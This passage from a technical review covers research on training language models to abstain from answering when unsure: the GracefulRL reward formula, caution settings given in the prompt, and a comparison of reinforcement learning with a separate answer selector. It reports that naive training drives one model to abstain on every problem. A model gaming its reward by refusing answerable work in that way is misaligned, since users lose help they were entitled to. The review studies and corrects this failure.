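*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents GracefulRL, which, unlike Abstain-R1, does not need labels that mark which questions are unanswerable. It uses the first reward scheme described above, with 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an error and *c* for an abstention. The model has to learn from its own results which problems it cannot solve.

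A single model was trained on five values of *c*, from 0 to 0.8 in steps of 0.2. The prompt expresses each value as a sentence instead of a number. For 0.8 the sentence is "Be quite careful and avoid guessing", and for 0.2 it tells the model to be optimistic but mindful of mistakes. A user could choose how cautious the model should be without retraining it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning often fails with this reward. Early in training, a model gets most hard problems wrong, so abstaining soon earns more than trying. Once nearly every sampled response is an abstention, nearly all of them earn *c*, and training has almost no differences in reward to learn from. When Arora and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model this way with *c* at 0.4, it ended up abstaining on every training problem. In a maze game where the program could retreat to a safe square, it stopped retreating when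 the reward for doing so was 0.1, and always retreated when the reward was 0.3 or more.

They therefore changed what training maximises for each problem:

(1 − *c*) log *P*(correct) + *c* log(1 − *P*(error))

The logarithm gives successes more weight when they are rare. Raising the chance of a correct answer from 1% to 2% increases its logarithm as much as raising it from 40% to 80%, so training still strongly encourages a model that almost always abstains to attempt the problem.

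The formula also determines how often the model should answer. Suppose the model's answers to a problem are correct with probability *q*. If *q* is at least *c*, the formula's value is highest when the model always answers, as under the simple rule. If *q* is lower, the value is highest when the model answers (1 − *c*) / (1 − *q*) of the time, whereas the simple rule would have it always abstain. With *c* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.1, that share is 22%. In practice, training estimates the probabilities from 32 sampled responses. If none is correct, the first term has no effect, and training favours only abstention.

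Arora and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models on about 17,000 maths problems. On problems from AIME, a difficult American competition, the 4-billion-parameter model gave wrong answers 79.1% of the time with the least cautious prompt and 8.9% with the most cautious. The share of correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points, so nearly all the answers it withheld would have been wrong. These abstentions were far more selective than those caused by the unanswerable example in the radiology prompts.

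The result for unanswerable questions is weaker. Arora and colleagues tested GracefulRL on 8,220 AbstentionBench questions, 44.7% of them unanswerable. Its average F1 for abstention rose from 0.472 with *c* at 0.2 to 0.677 with *c* at 0.8. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, scored 0.590. But abstaining on all 8,220 questions would give an F1 of about 0.62, so much of the rise could come from abstaining more often. The comparison with 0.62 is approximate because the reported figures appear to be averages over datasets. The scoring also differed. A program checked GracefulRL's responses for the exact phrase "I don't know", while a language model judged the chat model's responses and could accept other wordings.

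Arora and colleagues show the scores for individual datasets, including SQuAD 2.0 and QASPER, only in a chart, and note that the effect of the cautious prompts varied between them. One reason to expect this variation is that the model learned to abstain when its attempts at a problem were likely to fail, whereas a plausible but wrong date in a passage is easy for it to find.

### Training a separate selector

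A developer can change how a model answers, or leave the model alone and train a second component to decide which answers to show. Terven and colleagues compared the two approaches on Qwen3-14B in the main part of their October 2026 study. The model answered TriviaQA questions without any documents. A correct answer earned 1 − *t*, a wrong one lost *t*, and an abstention earned 0, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being right exceeds *t*.

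They trained four versions of the reinforcement learning approach, three times each, varying how responses were grouped and how the penalty was set. For the other approach, the unchanged model wrote four answers to each of 2,000 questions. The selector, a small set of added parameters on a copy of the model, learned to predict from the question and answer whether the answer was correct. The researchers adjusted its probabilities on 500 further questions, and the system showed an answer only if the probability exceeded *t*. They also tried a simpler filter based on the unchanged model's judgement of its answers, adjusted in the same way.

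The table averages results over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which were not used in the reinforcement learning. The second dataset, NQ-Open, consists of real search questions, and the researchers did not retrain or readjust anything for it.

| | TriviaQA: coverage | TriviaQA: selective accuracy | TriviaQA: score | NQ-Open: coverage | NQ-Open: selective accuracy | NQ-Open: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
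| Unchanged model, threshold in the prompt | 79.4% | 57.1% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 25.9% | −0.279 |
| Best version from reinforcement learning | 27.6% | 77.9% | +0.009 | 10.0% | 51.5% | −0.023 |
| Filter using the model's own judgement | 20.2% | 77.0% | +0.024 | 10.7% | 36.4% | −0.031 |
| Selector | 30.9% | 85.5% | +0.042 | 9.5% | 57.0% | −0.012 |

On TriviaQA, the selector showed more answers than the filter, and a larger share of them were right. It beat the filter in all three training runs. The differences between the reinforcement learning versions were too inconsistent to show that any of the changes helped.

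On the new dataset, NQ-Open, the selector still ranked correct answers above wrong ones better than the filter did, with an AUROC of 0.787 against 0.648. But its probabilities no longer matched the thresholds well enough to be useful, and a system that abstained on every question would have scored higher. This was partly because exact-match grading rejected some valid answers. Correcting the labels that the researchers reviewed by hand raised the selector's score to −0.004, still no better than always abstaining. Lavi and colleagues' internal direction likewise needed a new threshold for each dataset.

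The comparison doesn't show that selectors are better in general, partly because the selector learned from 2,000 questions and each reinforcement learning run from 504, although the selector's three runs took 1.9 hours in total and the twelve reinforcement learning runs took 23.7. The model may also have learned less from the reward than intended. Training compared each response with the average of the others in its group, and a correct answer always earns one point more than a wrong one, whatever the threshold. The penalty therefore cancels out unless some responses in the group abstain, so a first stage that teaches abstention by example, as in Abstain-R1, could matter a great deal.

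For questions about documents, a selector would need to check both whether an answer is likely to be right and whether the text supports it. Joren and colleagues do this by combining confidence with a sufficiency label. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* likewise found that separate signals for correctness and answerability led to better decisions than a single confidence threshold.
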